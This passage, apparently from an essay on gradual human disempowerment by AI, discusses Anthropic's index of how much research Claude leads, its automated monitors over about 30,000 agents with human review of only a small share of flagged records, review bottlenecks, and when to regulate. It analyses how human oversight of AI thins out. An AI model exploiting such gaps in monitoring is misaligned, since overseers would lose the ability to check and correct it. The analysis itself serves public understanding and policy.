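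Obedient AI could also help people more than Kulveit and colleagues allow. Voters with capable AI advisers might see the danger early, and tax or regulate AI companies while their votes still count. People who own shares in those companies would keep a legal claim on the profits even if no one needed their work. Both defences depend on the state continuing to enforce rights after its interests have changed.

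Oil offers a partial test, because a state with enough of it can manage without taxing its citizens' work. Many political scientists think that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power, though others dispute the evidence. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its people for money. The test is only partial because Norway still needs its people as teachers, engineers and soldiers.

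### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

AI companies may be the first places where human work becomes less necessary. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

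| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads (AL4) | Under 1% | 26% |
| Claude works alone (AL5) | Not reported | None |

In August, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. The rise in the AL4 share is striking, but the index is a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of AI-produced work. A small change in how raters distinguish "leads" from "collaborates" could reclassify many tasks.

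The index also measures who does the work, not who decides what it is for. A manager who gives Claude a project and can cancel it the next day has lost little authority, but her control is weaker if she no longer understands the result well enough to know when to cancel. Anthropic's figures on oversight are more direct evidence about human control. About 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A slower system picked out roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. People have to trust other AI systems to choose those 50, though they may well be the right ones.

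The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is already visible here. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a project used to need nine weeks of programming and one week of review. If AI does the programming almost instantly, the only way to go much faster is to review less. So far people remain in charge, but The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would "play a larger role soon".

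Outsiders can't easily follow this change. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic could stop publishing its index if the numbers became embarrassing.

### Acting early and the cost of haste

People may have more influence over AI now than they will later. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the company to bring back Sam Altman by threatening to quit, which worked because the company was worth little without them. A threat to quit over safety would carry less weight at a company where AI led most of the research. Rules are also easier to write before an industry comes to depend on not having them.

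But waiting can improve the choice. In the earlier example, two more years of research might raise the action's chance of helping from 60% to 70%.

| Influence lost each year | Expected benefit of acting now | Expected benefit of acting in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20*B* | 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32*B* |
| 50% | 0.20*B* | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10*B* |

Waiting is better if more than half of the influence remains afterward. Nobody has measured how fast influence over AI is declining, and the rate surely differs between an employee, a regulator and a voter.

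Making a change too quickly can also make it less likely to last. Companies that lobbied the European Union to postpone its rules for high-risk AI had a stronger argument because the technical standards were missing.

Acting quickly is easiest to justify when a mistake would be easy to correct. Legislators could require every frontier developer to publish figures like Anthropic's, have outsiders check them, and drop the requirement if it proved useless. In the meantime they would learn how quickly AI was taking over the developers' research. Better evidence that a rule would help is needed when its makers could not easily repeal it, as with a treaty that either superpower could keep in force with a veto. But if very capable AI is only a year or two away, that evidence may not arrive in time.
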